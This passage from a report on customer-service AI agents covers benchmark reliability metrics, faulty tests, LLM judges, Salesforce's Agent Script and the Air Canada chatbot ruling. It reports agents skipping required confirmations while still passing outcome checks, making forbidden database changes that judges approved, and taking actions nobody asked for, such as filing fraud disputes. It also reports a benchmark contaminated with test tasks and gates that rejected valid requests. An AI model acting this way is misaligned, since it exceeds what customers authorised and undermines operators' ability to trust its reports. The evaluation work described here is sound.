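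$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that progresses from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent by this measure, although its pass^4 goes up. So their result is compatible with the rise on the banking tasks.

Some testers now require longer runs of success. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test that checks whether an agent can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would pass 12% of the time.

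### Faults in the tests

Some failures in these tests are not the agent's fault. When Yao and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's failures, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) points out that small ambiguities in the policy or the expected database can also change whether an agent passes. In March 2026, Sierra corrected faulty tasks in the shop, airline and telecom tests after an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others. Scores from before and after are therefore not strictly comparable, which matters most when models score close to 100%.

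In December 2025, the Princeton researchers who run the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed all results for one type of agent because the examples in its prompt included tasks from the test.

The simulated customers can make mistakes too. In one conversation, GPT-4, playing the customer, approved an exchange for the wrong lamp without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also make such mistakes, so an agent should be able to handle them.

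The most important fault for a company is that the database check can miss a broken rule. The shop's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return. If the agent skips this step but processes the right return, the final database is the same and the agent passes. *CXBench* (2026) therefore scores the procedure separately from the outcome. Where a task calls for it, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) also checks the order of the agent's actions and whether the agent altered records it should have left alone. The 16 systems tested passed every check on between 64.3% and 83.6% of the 555 tasks.

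Companies often have another language model judge the conversations, since a working service has no list of correct outcomes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this method with others on 2,160 conversations from τ²-bench. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. The judge approved 10 or all 11 of them, depending on its input, and a stronger judge approved six. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred. Applying that rule requires knowing what was expected, which is easy in a benchmark but much harder in a live conversation.

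### Salesforce's scripted steps

Salesforce, a large business-software company, sells customer-service agents called Agentforce. In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar said that confidence in the models had fallen over the previous year because of their randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions. A spokesperson denied that Salesforce was backing away from language models and said it was being more deliberate about where it used them.

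Madhav Thattai, a senior executive for AI at Salesforce, made a similar argument in an interview with Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He said that models reason less consistently as processes get more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare.

Keenan's *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, which defends Salesforce, gives a few examples of what went wrong. At one customer, Vivint, agents did not send satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions. Others found that models began to skip steps when a prompt had more than eight instructions. These are anecdotes without numbers, but they fit the experiments in which models obeyed fewer of their rules as the list grew.

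Salesforce's remedy is Agent Script, a language in which developers mark which steps run as ordinary code and which go to the model. It is part of a version of Agentforce that became generally available in February 2026. Salesforce explains it with a bank transfer:

1. The script checks whether it has both account numbers and a valid amount. If something is missing, the model asks for it.
2. The script compares the amount with the transfer limit.
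3. It fetches the balance and checks that there is enough money.
4. If every check succeeds, it sets a variable called `validation_passed` to true.

Until then, the transfer function is not in the model's list of tools, so nothing the customer writes can make the model call it. Once available, the function takes the accounts and the amount from stored variables. If a check fails, the model explains the problem and offers alternatives, such as a smaller transfer. Like the research hybrids described earlier, this design combines a state machine that has an explicit dialogue state with a language model that handles the conversation. As in those hybrids, the model can still misread a request, and here it may then choose the wrong part of the script.

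Developers can also lose the guarantee by accident. They can schedule code to run after the model's reply, for example to enforce a business rule. But if an action is set to show its result directly to the customer, the software may exit early and skip that code. Salesforce advises developers to put anything essential at the start of the next stage.

### Evidence from outside the company

Salesforce sells the agents whose performance it reports. In *The “Intern” in the Machine*, the company says that combining scripts with testing in live use is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but it describes no comparison to support this figure. Morgan also mentions a claim by the chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the company's agents were about 93% accurate. That number means little unless we know which tasks the agents did and how their accuracy was scored.

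The independent evidence is mixed. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tested agents on customer-service procedures whose steps must follow a set order. An agent that received instructions based on the workflow's structure followed the procedures more reliably than one with a fixed prompt. This supports giving models a structure, but the paper did not test Agent Script. In the flowchart tests described earlier, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the whole procedure in its prompt.

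Im added checks, called gates, that could verify the agent's actions, correct them or end the conversation safely. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, probably because the evidence summary given to them left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so they rejected valid requests.

Salesforce moved in the opposite direction with one of its own agents. The agent had started recommending competitors' software to customers, so the company gave it a strict rule never to mention another company's product. This made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with a general instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it represents Salesforce. The company says the agent could then give useful advice without promoting competitors.

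### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A wrong answer can also have legal consequences, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers lower fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the same message linked to a page stating that the airline does not accept claims after travel.

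Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced rate within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that the terms of its tariff protected it.

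The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected all three arguments. He called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. He found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He rejected the tariff argument because Air Canada had not submitted the relevant terms. Rivers concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which amounted to negligent misrepresentation. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

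The Air Canada decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so an employee may have written the false sentence in advance. The legal reasoning would be the same either way. Barry Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today notes that the decision did not come from a court, but presents it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

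### What is worth scripting

A step is worth scripting when software can decide it from the company's records and a mistake would have serious consequences. Salesforce recommends using code for business rules, the order of steps and the checks before an action, and using the model to interpret requests and word replies. The table applies this division to three common steps.

| Step | What the script does | What the model does |
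|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Compares the customer's details with the account and blocks access until they match | Asks for the details and helps if something is unclear |
| Refund | Checks eligibility, calculates the amount and prevents a second payment | Finds out what the customer wants refunded and explains the result |
| Required notice | Shows approved wording and blocks the next step until it has done so | Answers questions about the notice |

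A scripted identity check that keeps out impostors can also reject legitimate callers. In Sierra's voice tests, a single misheard letter in a name or code could make the check fail, and these failures were the main obstacle to completing tasks. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reasoned before responding. Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, said that by May 2026 voice agents had closed most of the gap with text models that do not reason first. A company can avoid mishearing in the identity check by letting callers type the code.

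Refunds and exchanges sometimes need a scripted question as well as a rule that blocks forbidden actions. In one τ-bench task, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the shop allowed only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged the first item straight away, so the customer could no longer exchange the second. Blocking the second exchange enforces the policy but does not help the customer. The script would have to make the agent ask, before any exchange, whether the customer had listed every item.

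Fixed wording for required notices and deadlines prevents the model from inventing terms. The wording can still go out of date, so the chatbot and the website should take it from the same source.

Scripts work poorly for open-ended questions, explanations and tone, where a company can tolerate some variation and can't list every case. The rule against mentioning competitors failed for this reason. Turning all 698 of the bank's documents into code would also take a great deal of work, because the policies interact. The bank could let a model read them and still script the few actions that move money or close accounts.

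Before taking an action, the system has to determine whether the customer asked for it. Sierra found that many models did what the task required and then added something without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. A script can prevent this by asking the customer to confirm before it files a dispute. But the script relies on the model to recognise that a customer who writes "I've never heard of this shop" may want to file one.
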